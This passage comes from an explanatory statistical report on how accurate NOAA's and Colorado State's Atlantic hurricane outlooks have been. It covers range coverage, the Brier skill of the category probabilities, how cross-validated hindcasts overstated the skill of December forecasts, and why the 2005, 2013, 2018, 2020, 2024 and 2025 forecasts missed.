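| 2019 | 9–15: **18** | 4–8: 6 | 2–4: 3 |
| 2020 | 13–19: **30** | 6–10: **14** | 3–6: 6 |
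| 2021 | 13–20: **21** | 6–10: 7 | 3–5: 4 |
| 2024 | 17–25: 18 | 8–13: 11 | 4–7: 5 |
| 2025 | 13–19: 13 | 6–10: **5** | 3–5: 4 |
| 2026 | 8–14: 10 | 3–6: **1** | 1–3: 1 |

The ranges for 2009 and for 2024 to 2026 come from NOAA's own documents (NOAA 2009, 2025, 2026). Those for 2013 come from FSU COAPS, and the midpoint from NOAA's verification table. The others come from outlets that reported or reprinted NOAA's figures: UPI (2010); Mission Critical's *NOAA hurricane outlook indicates an above-normal Atlantic season* for 2011; metroforensics' *Updated outlook calls for 90 percent probability of below-normal season* (2015); Time (2018) for 2017; US Harbors' *NOAA Predicts Near Normal Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2019); Q1Medicare's *How accurate are the recent NOAA Atlantic hurricane forecasts?* for 2020; and *NOAA Is Latest Forecaster To Predict Above-Average Hurricane Season* (2021).

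The remaining seasons can be classified without the exact ends of the ranges. Time found that all three ranges were right in 2014, 2015 and 2016. For 2012, 2018, 2022 and 2023, NOAA's table gives the midpoint of each range, and nearly every outcome was close enough to the midpoint to be clearly inside the range or far enough from it to be clearly outside. Outcomes fell outside the ranges for named storms and hurricanes in 2012, major hurricanes in 2022 and named storms in 2023. The one close case is the 14 named storms of 2022, 3.5 below the midpoint. *NOAA's hurricane outlook misses one way* (Olson, 2026) lists 2006 as the only season since 2003 to fall below the range, so the 2022 count was within it.

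For all 18 seasons, the May ranges contained the outcome this often:

| May ranges, 2009–2026 | Inside | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Hurricanes | 11 of 18 | 61% |
| Major hurricanes | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| All three counts | 38 of 54 | 70% |

None of these shares is clearly different from 70%. If the true coverage were exactly 70%, 9 to 16 of the 18 outcomes would fall inside the range about 96% of the time. The high share for major hurricanes may also come from rounding. Storm counts are whole numbers, so a short range such as 1–3 can't have a probability of exactly 70%, and rounding it outward raises the coverage above that.

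Whether a range held sometimes depends on a single storm. In 2009, 2015, 2017 and 2025, the number of named storms was at one end of the range. For 2011, FSU COAPS lists 18 named storms, which is within the range, but 19 tropical storms in all, which is one too many. NOAA now uses 19. For 2020, NOAA's verification table lists six major hurricanes, which is within the range, but the official record now lists seven, which is one too many.

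All three ranges were right in 6 of the 18 seasons. That is 33%, close to the 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) expected if the three were independent.

NOAA's ACE ranges seem to have done worse than its ranges for counts. They contained the outcome in 7 of the 18 seasons and missed it in 5. In the other 6, ACE exceeded the midpoint of the range by 39% to 52% of the median. NOAA's ACE ranges have extended 30% to 58% of the median on either side of the midpoint, so these six outcomes were near the upper limit and several were probably misses. Coverage was therefore between 39% and 72%.

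### Which way the ranges missed

Olson's tally, which an AI agent compiled, covers named storms in NOAA's May outlooks from 2003 to 2025. The number of storms fell within the forecast range in 14 of 23 seasons, or 61%, and exceeded the upper limit in 8 of the 9 others. Olson concludes that when the May outlook is wrong, the season is almost always worse than forecast.

That conclusion is right for named storms but not for hurricanes. Of the seven hurricane ranges that missed between 2009 and 2026, three were too low (2012, 2017 and 2020) and four were too high (2009, 2013, 2025 and 2026). Two of the three major hurricane ranges that missed were also too high. From 2000 to 2024, NOAA's May midpoints were too low by an average of 2.5 named storms, but only 0.35 hurricanes and 0.13 major hurricanes.

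Olson attributes the one-sided misses to the active period that began in 1995, but a busier Atlantic should have produced the same bias in the hurricane forecasts. More likely, the forecasters' ranges have lagged behind the count of named storms, which has risen much faster than the count of hurricanes.

### August ranges

The August ranges held about as often as the May ones. From 2009 to 2026, they contained the actual number of hurricanes in 12 of 18 seasons and the number of major hurricanes in 13 or 14. They contained the number of named storms in between 8 and 14 seasons. That count is uncertain because in six seasons the outcome was 2.5 to 4 storms from the midpoint, near the edge of a typical August range.

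The August forecasts are much more accurate than the May ones, but coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the stated range, does not fully reflect this. One reason is that NOAA narrows its ranges a little when it updates them. In 2010, 2015, 2020, 2025 and 2026, the range for named storms spanned an average of 6.4 storms in May and 5.4 in August. Coverage also counts all misses equally, whatever their size. In 2005, the number of named storms exceeded the top of the May range by 13 and the top of the August range by 7. In 2020, the excess fell from 11 to 5.

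An updated outlook can also narrow its ranges too much. In May 2015 NOAA forecast 6–11 named storms, 3–6 hurricanes and 0–2 major hurricanes, and all three ranges held. According to metroforensics, NOAA cut them in August to 6–10, 1–4 and 0–1 and gave a 90% chance of a below-normal season, its highest confidence up to then. The season was below normal, but it had 11 named storms and 2 major hurricanes, so two of the three new ranges failed.

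In 2026, the range for hurricanes instead widened from 3–6 in May to 2–6 in August, and the other two ranges stayed the same width. Blake and colleagues had called this pattern unexpected 16 years earlier.

### The chances of a busy or quiet season

NOAA's category probabilities are harder to judge than its ranges because each season gives only one outcome. These are the probabilities of an above-normal season in ten May outlooks:

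| Season | Chance of above normal | Above normal? |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 70% | Yes |
| 2006 | 80% | No |
| 2010 | 85% | Yes |
| 2014 | 10% | No |
| 2019 | 30% | Yes |
| 2020 | 60% | Yes |
| 2021 | 60% | Yes |
| 2024 | 85% | Yes |
| 2025 | 60% | Yes |
| 2026 | 10% | No |

NOAA gave an above-normal season an average probability of 55%, and 7 of the 10 seasons were above normal. Its probabilities may have been slightly too low, but ten seasons are too few to tell.

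The Brier score for these outlooks is 0.18. From 1995 to 2025, 71% of seasons were above normal, and a forecaster who gave that probability every year would have scored 0.21. Against that forecaster, the ordinary skill score formula gives NOAA +0.16. This comparison is a little unfair to NOAA, since nobody knew the 71% figure in advance. Against a forecaster who gave each category one chance in three, NOAA's skill would be +0.49.

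The result against the 71% baseline depends on single seasons. Leaving out 2026 lowers NOAA's skill to −0.10, and leaving out 2006 raises it to +0.30. During a long run of busy years, most of an outlook's advantage over a constant forecast comes from the few seasons that are not busy.

NOAA's August updates sometimes move toward the eventual outcome and sometimes away from it. Between May and August 2010, NOAA (2010) raised the chance of an above-normal season from 85% to 90%, and the season was very busy. In 2026 it raised the chance of a below-normal season from 55% to 75%, and the season was below normal. But in August 2025 it lowered the chance of an above-normal season from 60% to 50%, according to Dillon News' *Prediction Remains On Track For Above-Normal Atlantic Hurricane Season*, and the season was above normal.

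### Colorado State's intervals and probabilities of exceedance

Colorado State bases its ranges on the past errors of its methods, using a procedure that Klotzbach and colleagues take from Saunders and colleagues. To cross-validate the forecasting equation, the team leaves out one year, fits the equation to the other years, "forecasts" the missing year and records the error. Repeating this for every year gives several decades of errors. The team then fits a statistical distribution to the errors and uses it to find the range that should contain 70% of outcomes.

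The fitted distribution doesn't have to be symmetric, which matters most for ACE because a season's ACE can't fall below zero but can be double the average. In April 2025 Colorado State forecast an ACE of 155 with a 70% range of 102 to 215, which extends 53 units below the forecast and 60 above it. Tropical Storm Risk's ranges in the FSU COAPS archive use the older, symmetric form, such as 131 ± 55 for 2013.

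A fitted distribution also gives the probability of exceedance, the chance that activity will be greater than any chosen level. If the April 2025 range left equal probabilities on either side, the forecast gave an 85% chance of an ACE above 102 and a 15% chance of one above 215. An insurer whose losses mount above a particular level can use such a probability directly, but can't do the same with a single predicted value.

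Saunders and colleagues recommended this format after the 2018 season, when activity was about 25% above average although forecasters in early August had expected a quiet year. They examined three measures of Atlantic wind and sea temperature that explain about half of the long-term variation in hurricane activity. Even using the actual values for August and September 2018, they found only about a 5% chance of a season as active as the one that occurred. An outcome with that probability should still occur about twice in 43 years of forecasts. A forecast that included the 5% figure would have correctly described such a season as unlikely but possible.

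Probabilities of extreme seasons are based on very little data. For July to December 2010, the Met Office's *Seasonal Tropical Storm Outlook for the North Atlantic* (2010) gave a 39% chance of more than 25 storms and a 34% chance of an ACE above 250. The whole season had 19 storms and an ACE of 165. The Met Office had advised caution because only three of the years it used to develop the method had an ACE above 200.

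### Why 36 checks are not 36 tests

Klotzbach and colleagues checked their 2025 intervals, which covered nine quantities forecast on four dates from April to August. The outcome fell inside 26 of the 36 intervals, or 72%. This is very little evidence about whether the method is calibrated, even though 72% is close to the stated 70%.

The four dates add almost nothing, because the forecasts hardly changed and Colorado State compared all four with the same outcome. Eight of the nine quantities had the same result on every date:

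| Quantity in 2025 | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| Hurricane days, major hurricanes, major hurricane days, ACE, ACE west of 60°W, net tropical cyclone activity | 4 of 4 each |
| Named storms | 2 of 4 |
| Named storm days, hurricanes | 0 of 4 each |

The nine quantities also overlap. Every hurricane is also a named storm, ACE west of 60°W made up 77% of total ACE, and net tropical cyclone activity averages six of the other quantities, each expressed as a percentage of its normal value.

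Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect of such overlap. If n checks all have the same correlation r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent checks. With 36 checks and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The true correlations differ from pair to pair, so this is only an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.2 would leave fewer than five.

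If the 2025 season had produced a weak fourteenth named storm that lasted two days, four of the failed intervals would have contained the outcome, and the score would have been 83%. Colorado State needs many seasons of results to find out whether the intervals are calibrated.

### Calibration without skill

A forecaster's ranges can contain the outcome exactly as often as claimed over many seasons, even if the forecaster can't tell one season from another. Someone who gave a 71% chance of an above-normal season every year from 1995 to 2025 would have been perfectly calibrated without indicating which years were more likely to be active.

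Fixed ranges, repeated every year from 2009 to 2026, would also have contained the outcome as often as NOAA's May ranges did. For named storms, a fixed range of 13–20 and NOAA's ranges were each right in 12 of the 18 seasons. For hurricanes, a fixed range of 5–10 and NOAA's ranges were each right in 11. NOAA's ranges were slightly narrower. In the 12 seasons in the table above, they spanned an average of 6.4 named storms and 4 hurricanes, compared with 7 and 5 for the fixed ranges. The fixed ranges were also chosen with hindsight.

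NOAA's May ranges for named storms and the fixed range both missed the very busy 2020 and 2021 seasons, but their other misses came in different years. The fixed range missed the quiet seasons of 2009, 2014, 2015 and 2026, all of which NOAA's ranges got right. NOAA's ranges missed 2011, 2012, 2019 and 2023, when more storms formed than it expected. NOAA's outlooks therefore contained information, mostly about quiet seasons, but their misses in busy seasons offset that advantage, and they were right no more often than the fixed range.

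## Retrospective tests that promised more than the forecasts delivered

Colorado State used to publish its first numerical forecast in December, about nine months before the peak of the hurricane season. When the team tested its December equations on past seasons, the equations explained about half of the year-to-year variation in hurricane activity. The 20 December forecasts it issued for the 1992 to 2011 seasons explained almost none of the variation, and the team then stopped issuing numerical forecasts in December.

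Forecasters usually test a new method on past seasons, in what they call a hindcast, because testing it on real forecasts would take a decade or more.

### Twenty years of December forecasts

Gray and colleagues published the first equations for December forecasts in 1992. According to Klotzbach and Gray's *Updated 6–11 month prediction of Atlantic basin seasonal hurricane activity*, the predictors included two measures of West African rainfall and the quasi-biennial oscillation, extrapolated to the coming season. The team fitted the equations to the seasons from 1950 to 1990 and cross-validated them by predicting each season from the others. The equations explained 40% of the variance in named storms, 47% in hurricanes and 58% in major hurricanes in this test, but had no skill in ten years of real forecasts.

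In December 2002 the team switched to new equations, which left out African rainfall and gave less weight to the quasi-biennial oscillation. Gray and Klotzbach wrote in *Extended Range Forecast of Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Activity* (2003) that a hindcast is a valid guide as long as the atmosphere keeps behaving as it has in the past, and added, "We have no reason for thinking that it will not." The team introduced a third set of equations, with fewer predictors, in December 2007.

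Klotzbach and Gray (2011), in *Qualitative Discussion of Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Activity for 2012*, reported how all three had done:

| Equations first used | Seasons fitted | Variance explained under cross-validation | Real-time result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | 1950–1990 | 40–58%, depending on the quantity | No skill, 1992–2001 |
| December 2002 | 1950–2001 | 28–57%, depending on the quantity | Correlation of 0.13, 2002–2011 |
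| December 2007 | 1950–2007 | Similar to the 2002 equations | No skill, 2008–2011 |

They contrasted the 0.13 with a hindcast correlation of 0.79 for net tropical cyclone activity, the index that averages six measures of a season. That comparison is a little too harsh, because 0.79 corresponds to 62% of the variance, the figure Gray and Klotzbach gave for the equations fitted to all 52 seasons at once. Under cross-validation the figure was 46%, a correlation of about 0.68, which still leaves most of the gap.

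Over all 20 seasons, the December forecasts had a correlation of 0.04 with the outcomes. Bad luck doesn't plausibly explain this, because if the true correlation had been about 0.7, as the cross-validated tests implied, the chance of a result this low would have been less than 1 in 1,000. But 20 seasons are too few to rule out a little skill. The result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.47, which would mean the forecasts explained about a fifth of the variance in outcomes.

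Klotzbach and Gray said they were "very disappointed", and Klotzbach told Claims Journal that forecasting so far ahead was "just about as good as making a guess". They replaced the numerical forecasts with four scenarios, which depended on the strength of the Atlantic's ocean circulation and on whether El Niño developed. For 2012 they gave chances of 15%, 45%, 30% and 10% to net activity of about 180, 140, 75 and 40, where 100 is the 1950–2000 average. Weighted by probability, these average 117. The scenarios in *Qualitative Discussion of Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Activity for 2014* (Klotzbach and Gray, 2013) average 110. The new December outlook was therefore close to a constant forecast, which was reasonable given the record.

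### How a cross-validated hindcast can mislead

Cross-validation fits the equation without the season being predicted. It doesn't remove that season's influence on the choice of predictors if the forecaster chose them after looking at every season.

*Revised Prediction of Seasonal Atlantic Basin Tropical Cyclone Activity from 1 August* (Klotzbach, 2007) describes how predictors were chosen for a later set of August equations. Klotzbach used a global weather dataset with values at more than 10,000 points, spaced every 2.5 degrees of latitude and longitude. Klotzbach used a website to map how strongly sea temperature or air pressure at each point had correlated with hurricane activity, and areas with strong correlations became candidates. The December equations of 2002 came from the same dataset. Their predictors included air pressure in the Gulf of Alaska in October and November, and the height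 of a pressure level over western North America in September. Gray and Klotzbach offered a physical reason for each predictor. Still, anyone who can choose the variable, the months and the edges of the area has a very large number of possible predictors.

A calculation shows how much this freedom is worth. Suppose a forecaster has 40 past seasons and some candidate predictors that are all random numbers, with no connection to hurricanes. The forecaster keeps the one that correlates best with past activity, fits an equation and cross-validates it. These are the typical (median) results:

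| Random candidates | Best correlation, ignoring its sign | Variance "explained" | Cross-validated skill score | Skill score on new seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1% | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 9% | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 18% | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 26% | +0.22 | −0.26 |

Cross-validation works as intended with a single candidate, giving a score slightly below zero, but with 1,000 candidates it gives a worthless equation a respectable +0.22. On new seasons that equation does worse than climatology because its forecasts vary in ways unrelated to actual hurricane activity.

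Real equations combine several predictors, which makes the problem worse. If the forecaster picks three of the 100 random candidates, adding at each step the one that most improves the fit, the equation typically explains a little over 40% of the variance and has a cross-validated score of roughly 30%. The 2002 December equations scored 29% in cross-validation for named storms, so a search among random numbers could have done as well. Such a search would rarely have matched their 57% for major hurricanes, so some of the relationships may have been real at the time, or the forecasters may have searched more than 100 candidates.

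In *Pitfalls of cross validation*, a lecture for seasonal forecasters, Tippett (2010) describes a real case in which someone took 40 runs of a climate model, kept the runs that best matched past observations, kept the best-matching patterns within those runs, and only then cross-validated. The correlation was 0.84. When Tippett applied the same steps to random numbers 1,000 times, the average correlation was 0.8.

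The remedy is to repeat the whole search each time a season is left out, so that the omitted season doesn't influence which predictors are chosen. Even then, if a forecaster compares many equations and reports the best cross-validated score, that score is partly luck. Gray and Klotzbach did something similar in 2003 when they chose up to five of six predictors for each of eight quantities, stopping when the cross-validated score no longer rose. They meant this to reduce overfitting, in which an equation is fitted to accidents of the past data. It probably did, but the score was no longer an independent check because they had used it to choose the predictors. Tippett therefore recommends three separate sets of data: one to fit the equations, one to choose among them and one to measure the skill of the chosen equation.

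Cross-validation also assumes that the season left out is independent of those left in. Tippett tested this assumption with forecasts of sea temperature six months ahead. Leaving out one month at a time selected an equation with 66 components and gave an average correlation of 0.64. Leaving out a whole year at a time selected one with 6 components, and the correlation fell to 0.42. Ocean temperatures change slowly, so the months on either side of an omitted month contained much of the same information.

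Hurricane seasons have a similar problem on a longer scale. The Atlantic was active from 1950 to 1969 and quiet from 1970 to 1994. Any measurement that shifted once, around 1970, will correlate with hurricane activity over 1950–1990, even if it can't help predict how one year will differ from the next. Leaving out 1975 doesn't reveal this, because 1974 and 1976 are still in the data.

Finally, some of the inputs were themselves forecasts. Of the ten candidate predictors Owens and Landsea list for the December equations in use around 2001, four were forecasts of El Niño conditions. But in 2011 Klotzbach and Gray wrote that no model had shown skill at predicting El Niño 9 to 12 months ahead. The 2002 equations replaced the explicit El Niño forecast with autumn pressure patterns that had tended to come before El Niño or La Niña, so they still depended on anticipating El Niño, though less visibly.

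### Two predictors that faded

The quasi-biennial oscillation, the switch between easterly and westerly winds high above the equator, had been part of Colorado State's forecasts since 1984. Gray hypothesized that the easterly phase increases wind shear near the tops of storms and weakens them. The oscillation was attractive as a predictor because it is regular enough to extrapolate months ahead.

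*Using the QBO to predict the number of hurricanes hitting the U.S.* (Coughlin, 2007) reports a test done for RMS, a company that models catastrophe risk for insurers. Using data from 1953 to 2006, Coughlin correlated the winds of the quasi-biennial oscillation (QBO) at many heights, in each month before the season, with the number of hurricanes in the whole Atlantic and the number that struck the US coast. None of the correlations was statistically significant, even though searching so many heights and months made it easier to find one by chance.

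Coughlin then predicted each year's hurricanes from the average of other years in the same phase of the oscillation, using the July winds that Colorado State used. The alternative was to predict the average of all other years:

| | Error using the oscillation | Error using the long-term mean |
|---|---|---|
| US landfalls, all hurricanes | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| US landfalls, major hurricanes | 1.22 | 1.18 |
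| Whole Atlantic, all hurricanes | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Whole Atlantic, major hurricanes | 3.48 | 3.51 |

Coughlin labels these root mean squared errors, but they are so large that they must be mean squared errors. The oscillation made three of the four predictions slightly worse and the fourth very slightly better. It made all four predictions worse for averages over the next five years, which were Coughlin's main interest.

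One objection is that Coughlin tested the oscillation alone. Klotzbach and colleagues argue that a predictor only weakly correlated with hurricanes can still improve an equation that contains two or three others. That is true, but testing combinations makes it harder to tell a real predictor from one that fits past seasons by chance. Ten candidates give ten equations with one predictor and 120 with three, so there are many more chances of an accidental fit.

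West African rainfall had a more direct physical link to Atlantic hurricanes, many of which grow from disturbances that drift off the African coast. Forecasters took drought in the Sahel as a sign of weaker disturbances, drier air and more wind shear. Klotzbach gives three possible reasons why the predictor failed. The link may have broken down, the quality of rainfall measurements may have changed, or rainfall and hurricane activity may have varied together from decade to decade rather than from year to year. The third would fit the shift around 1970. In 2011 Klotzbach and Gray still had no good explanation, except that the first December equations could not account for the Atlantic's change to an active phase in 1995.

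The August equations also used both predictors, and they lost skill too. In hindcasts for 1950–1990, the equations had explained over 60% of the variance in major hurricane activity. Owens and Landsea found that in real-time forecasts from 1990 to 2001, they explained 25% of the variance in the number of major hurricanes. The June equations explained 1%.

By August 2001 the equations used 16 predictors, in combinations that varied with the quantity being forecast, and their results were no longer consistent with one another. They implied that after 1 August the Atlantic would have 25% fewer named storms than average but 10% more days with a major hurricane. Klotzbach concluded that the equations had probably overfitted the data because they used so many predictors.

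### The forecasters' reply

The Colorado State team still relies on hindcasts. Its "cardinal rule", which Klotzbach and colleagues repeated in 2025, is to issue no forecast unless the method has shown substantial skill in hindcasts over at least 30 years. The team now uses three or four predictors in each statistical equation.

Klotzbach's August equations of 2007 were a serious attempt to do better. They used four predictors to forecast only net activity, and the team scaled all the other quantities from that forecast. Klotzbach fitted the equations to 1949–1989 and tested them on 1990–2005 and 1900–1948. These tests were not fully independent, because Klotzbach kept a predictor only if it explained at least another 2% of the variance in all three periods. But a predictor is much less likely to work by chance in three separate periods than in one. Equations fitted to 1949–2005 explained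 52% of the variance in those years and 47% in 1900–1948.

The 30-year rule is a weak safeguard by itself. All three sets of December equations met it, with 41, 52 and 58 seasons of data. The third also had fewer predictors than the second and still showed no skill, although four seasons are too few to judge it.

The team also changed its view of how well forecasters need to understand the physics behind a relationship. In *Summary of 2011 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Klotzbach and Gray, 2011), dated 30 November, they wrote that "data mining" has the benefit of letting forecasters use a relationship at once, without fully understanding the physics. They were confident that their hindcasts would lead to "appreciable real-time skill". A week later, in the paper that ended the numerical December forecasts, they wrote that the failure of hindcasts to deliver such skill requires forecasters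 to insist on understanding the links as fully as possible.

That paper also said that the April forecasts had begun to show significant skill in recent years, and the team repeated this in 2013. The figures for net activity show why it seemed so:

| Season | December forecast | April forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 195 | 195 | 85 |
| 2007 | 140 | 185 | 99 |
| 2008 | 125 | 160 | 162 |
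| 2009 | 135 | 105 | 69 |
| 2010 | 140 (midpoint of a range) | 160 | 196 |
| 2011 | 180 | 175 | 137 |

From 2008 to 2011, the April forecasts typically missed by 32 points, compared with 47 for predicting those four seasons' own average every year. With 2006 and 2007 included, the April forecasts typically missed by 63 points, almost the same as the December forecasts' 64 and worse than the 51 from predicting 100 every year.

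The improvement did not last. Since 2010, Colorado State's early forecasts have been no more accurate than the ten-year mean.

Klotzbach and colleagues say that three or four predictors together can explain 50–60% of the variance in hurricane activity. In real time, the August forecasts of named storms have explained about that much, but the December and April forecasts have explained very little, even though the hindcast figures for all three were similar.

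Colorado State's newer hybrid forecasts may do better in April because they rely less on old correlations. In April 2026 they came closer to the outcome than the statistical equation did, but they were still much too high, and this is only one season.

### What a hindcast can establish

A poor hindcast is a much stronger reason to withhold a forecast than a good hindcast is to issue one. Forecasters have long known this. Klotzbach wrote in 2007 that cross-validated skill is generally considered an upper limit on the skill to expect from real-time forecasts.

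Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021) point out in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* that a hindcast can also underestimate skill if the test period happened to be hard to predict. They consider overestimates more likely, because hindcasts often use information that nobody had at the time. Their example is El Niño forecasts from climate models, which need a correction for each model's systematic error. The models did about as well as a simple statistical equation when the researchers calculated the correction from the same years they were testing, but several did worse than the equation when the correction used only earlier years.

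Tippett's three sets of data are hard to get for hurricanes. Splitting 60 seasons three ways leaves 20 for measuring skill, and a correlation of 0.4 over 20 seasons is not clearly different from zero. Older seasons help only if their storm counts and weather records are good enough. The cleanest test uses seasons that came after the forecaster chose the method, but each year adds only one.

An optimistic hindcast also makes a forecast's uncertainty ranges too narrow if they are based on cross-validated errors, as Colorado State's now are. If it had used this method with the 2002 December equations, which appeared to explain 46% of the variance in net activity, its ranges would have been about 27% narrower than climatology's. If the equations actually explained none of it, ranges meant to contain the outcome 70% of the time would have done so at most about 55% of the time.

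## Seasons the forecasters got wrong

In August 2013 Colorado State forecast eight hurricanes for the season, and two formed. If eight was the true rate, two or fewer would form by chance about once in 73 seasons, so bad luck could explain the miss. But meteorologists found that the weather over the Atlantic that summer was unusually unfavorable for storms, so the true rate was probably below eight. Most famous misses also have more than one plausible cause.

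A seasonal outlook can fail because forecasters misjudge a driver of hurricane activity, such as the strength of El Niño. It can also fail when they predict the drivers correctly but the usual relationship between those drivers and hurricanes doesn't hold that year. Even if they predict the expected number of hurricanes exactly, chance can produce an unusually high or low count. Better ocean forecasts would reduce the first kind of error and better equations might reduce the second, but no improvement in forecasting would reduce the third.

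### A test for bad luck

To check whether chance alone could explain a miss, assume that the forecast number was the true rate. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of a count at least as far off in the same direction. For 2013, this is the probability of no hurricanes, one or two at a rate of eight:

e^(−8) × (1 + 8 + 8²/2) = 0.000335 × 41 = 0.014

The table shows the test results for Colorado State's forecasts for seven seasons. The last column includes only storms that formed after the team issued the forecast.

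| Season | Forecast | Outcome | Probability, whole season | Probability, storms still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, early | 13 named storms | 28 | 0.02% (1 in 4,900) | same |
| 2005, August | 20 named storms | 28 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2013, August | 8 hurricanes | 2 | 1.4% | same |
| 2018, August | 5 hurricanes | 8 | 13% | 8% |
| 2020, early | 16 named storms | 30 | 0.11% (1 in 900) | same |
| 2020, August | 24 named storms | 30 | 13% | 8% |
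| 2024, August | 12 hurricanes | 11 | 46% | 46% |
| 2025, August | 8 hurricanes | 5 | 19% | same |
| 2026, August | 4 hurricanes | 1 | 9% | same |

The last column matters because only the storms that have yet to form are uncertain. Two of the 2018 hurricanes formed in July, so Colorado State's August forecast of five for the season was a forecast of three more. Six more formed, and six when three were forecast is more surprising than eight when five were forecast.

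People single out 2013 from many seasons because it was such a bad miss, so its low probability is weak evidence against the forecasts. Even if every forecast rate from 2000 to 2026 had been exactly right, there would be a 31% chance of at least one shortfall as unlikely as the one in 2013. Including equally unlikely excesses raises the chance to 53%.

Colorado State's spring forecast for 2005 was 13 named storms, and 28 formed. Chance alone would produce an excess that unlikely in 27 seasons only about 0.5% of the time, so 13 was almost certainly not the true rate. Forecasters never know the rate exactly. The mean squared error of Colorado State's early forecasts was 32.6 over seasons that averaged 16 named storms. Chance would account for about 16 of that, which leaves a typical error of about four storms in the rate itself. With errors of that size, the probability of 28 or more storms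 after a forecast of 13 rises to about 1 in 85. This estimate is generous to the forecasters, because 2005 and 2020 themselves supply much of the error. Estimating the error from the other 25 seasons gives a probability of about 1 in 900.

### 2005 and 2020: far more storms than forecast

The spring forecasts for the two busiest seasons on record were too low for chance to be the main explanation. In April 2005 Colorado State forecast 7 hurricanes, and 15 formed. If 7 had been the right average to expect, the probability of 15 or more would have been about 1 in 175. In April 2020 it forecast 8, and 14 formed. The probability of 14 or more, with an average of 8, is about 1 in 29. The misses look larger in named storms than in hurricanes, partly because the named-storm counts include weak, short-lived storms, especially in 2020.

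In both years Colorado State had raised its forecast of named storms substantially by August, which suggests that much of the spring error came from conditions that became clear in early summer. In 2005 the tropical Atlantic was the warmest on record up to then, and a record seven named storms had formed by the end of July.

In April 2020, Colorado State expected a neutral Pacific or perhaps a weak La Niña, but a moderate La Niña developed. In *A Hyperactive End to the Atlantic Hurricane Season October–November 2020*, Klotzbach, Wood and colleagues (2022) examined the last two months of the season, when six hurricanes formed. They attribute the activity to an unusually warm Caribbean and to low wind shear, which La Niña had probably caused. They also found that a statistical model using Atlantic and Pacific conditions from July to September would have predicted a busy end to the season.

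The 2020 forecast was wrong at least partly because forecasters misjudged La Niña. The information that would have improved the forecast was available by the end of September, but not in April. However, La Niña explains the autumn storms better than the summer ones, and nine named storms had already formed by early August.

### 2013: a quiet season without El Niño

The 2013 season had only two hurricanes, tying the satellite-era record low set in 1982, even though the two drivers that forecasters watch most closely both favoured hurricanes. The tropical Atlantic was warm, and there was no El Niño, the usual explanation for a very quiet season. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The ultra-quiet Atlantic hurricane season is setting records, thanks to El Niño* (2026), the tropical Pacific was slightly cooler than normal.

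Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the atmosphere further north in *Extratropical Impacts on Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (2016). Large meanders in the jet stream, a band of fast winds high above the middle latitudes, sometimes grow until they overturn, like surf breaking on a beach. This happened unusually often over the Atlantic in August 2013. The breaking waves carried cold, dry air into the tropics and increased the wind shear there, both of which hinder developing storms.

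They then checked this explanation against other years. The jet stream pattern that accompanied the wave breaking correlated with the number of Atlantic hurricanes about as well as the relative warmth of the tropical Atlantic did, and better than an El Niño index. This makes the explanation much more credible than if it fit only the season it was meant to explain.

When Klotzbach and Gray reviewed their forecast, they instead attributed most of the error to an unusually sharp weakening of the Atlantic's ocean circulation during the spring. Both explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for forecasting, because ocean circulation changes slowly enough to be useful months ahead, while nobody can predict wave breaking that early.

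Whether wave breaking counts as a driver or as luck is also partly a matter of definition. A forecaster who knew in July how often the waves would break in August would have lowered the forecast rate, so by that standard the rate was wrong. Actual forecasters can't know this in July, so for them wave breaking is unpredictable variation and the miss can be called bad luck.

### 2018: a busy season in unfavourable conditions

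The 2018 season shows that a forecaster can predict the conditions correctly and still get the count wrong. Colorado State forecast seven hurricanes in April. By August it had cut the number to five because the tropical Atlantic had become unusually cool, but eight formed.

Saunders and colleagues found that even the actual winds and sea temperatures in August and September pointed to a quiet season. Perfect forecasts of those conditions would therefore not have improved the outlook.

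That rules out a misjudged driver, at least among those they examined, but it can't show whether the usual relationship between those drivers and hurricane activity broke down or the season was active by chance. Their 5% probability for such an active season reflects how far past seasons departed from that relationship. Some of those departures were chance, and others came from influences the calculation leaves out.

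The August forecast may have been too low partly because two of the eight hurricanes, Michael and Oscar, formed in October, after the two months that the calculation covers. Without them the season would have had six hurricanes, only one more than forecast.

The April forecast of seven was closer than the August forecast of five, even though the forecasters described the season better in August. They had good reason to use what they had learned in between, because the Atlantic was less favourable than they had thought in April.

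### The lulls of 2024 and 2025

In both 2024 and 2025, the Atlantic was quiet during what is usually its busiest time of year, but the forecasts of total activity were not badly wrong in either season.

Colorado State University issued its August 2024 forecast with "above-normal confidence", citing extremely warm water and a Pacific that was neutral or turning toward La Niña. But for the first time since 1968, no new named storm formed between 13 August and 8 September. That September, the team suggested several reasons. The West African monsoon had shifted north, so the disturbances that often grow into hurricanes left the continent over cooler water. The upper atmosphere was exceptionally warm, which made the air more stable and thunderstorms weaker. Strong easterly winds at high altitude had increased wind shear over the eastern Atlantic. A pattern of tropical rainfall that moves around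 the world over several weeks was also in an unfavourable phase.

Judged by the first week of September alone, the August forecast looked like a complete failure, but seven hurricanes formed after 24 September. The final count of 11 was only one below the forecast. ACE was 162 instead of the predicted 230, an error that the hurricane count alone doesn't show.

In August 2025, before the season's peak, Colorado State University warned that its outlook was more uncertain than usual because the Atlantic was warm but shear over the Caribbean was already strong. Klotzbach and colleagues blamed that year's lull on dry air and high-altitude troughs. Kerry Emanuel pointed to another factor, warm air above the Atlantic, in an interview with The Spokesman-Review. A hurricane draws its energy from the contrast between warm water and the colder air high above it. When the air warms along with the water,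 a storm's potential intensity, the highest wind speed it could theoretically reach, may not rise and can even fall. Emanuel said potential intensity was below normal over much of the tropical Atlantic in 2025 but high in the Caribbean, where Hurricane Melissa reached Category 5.

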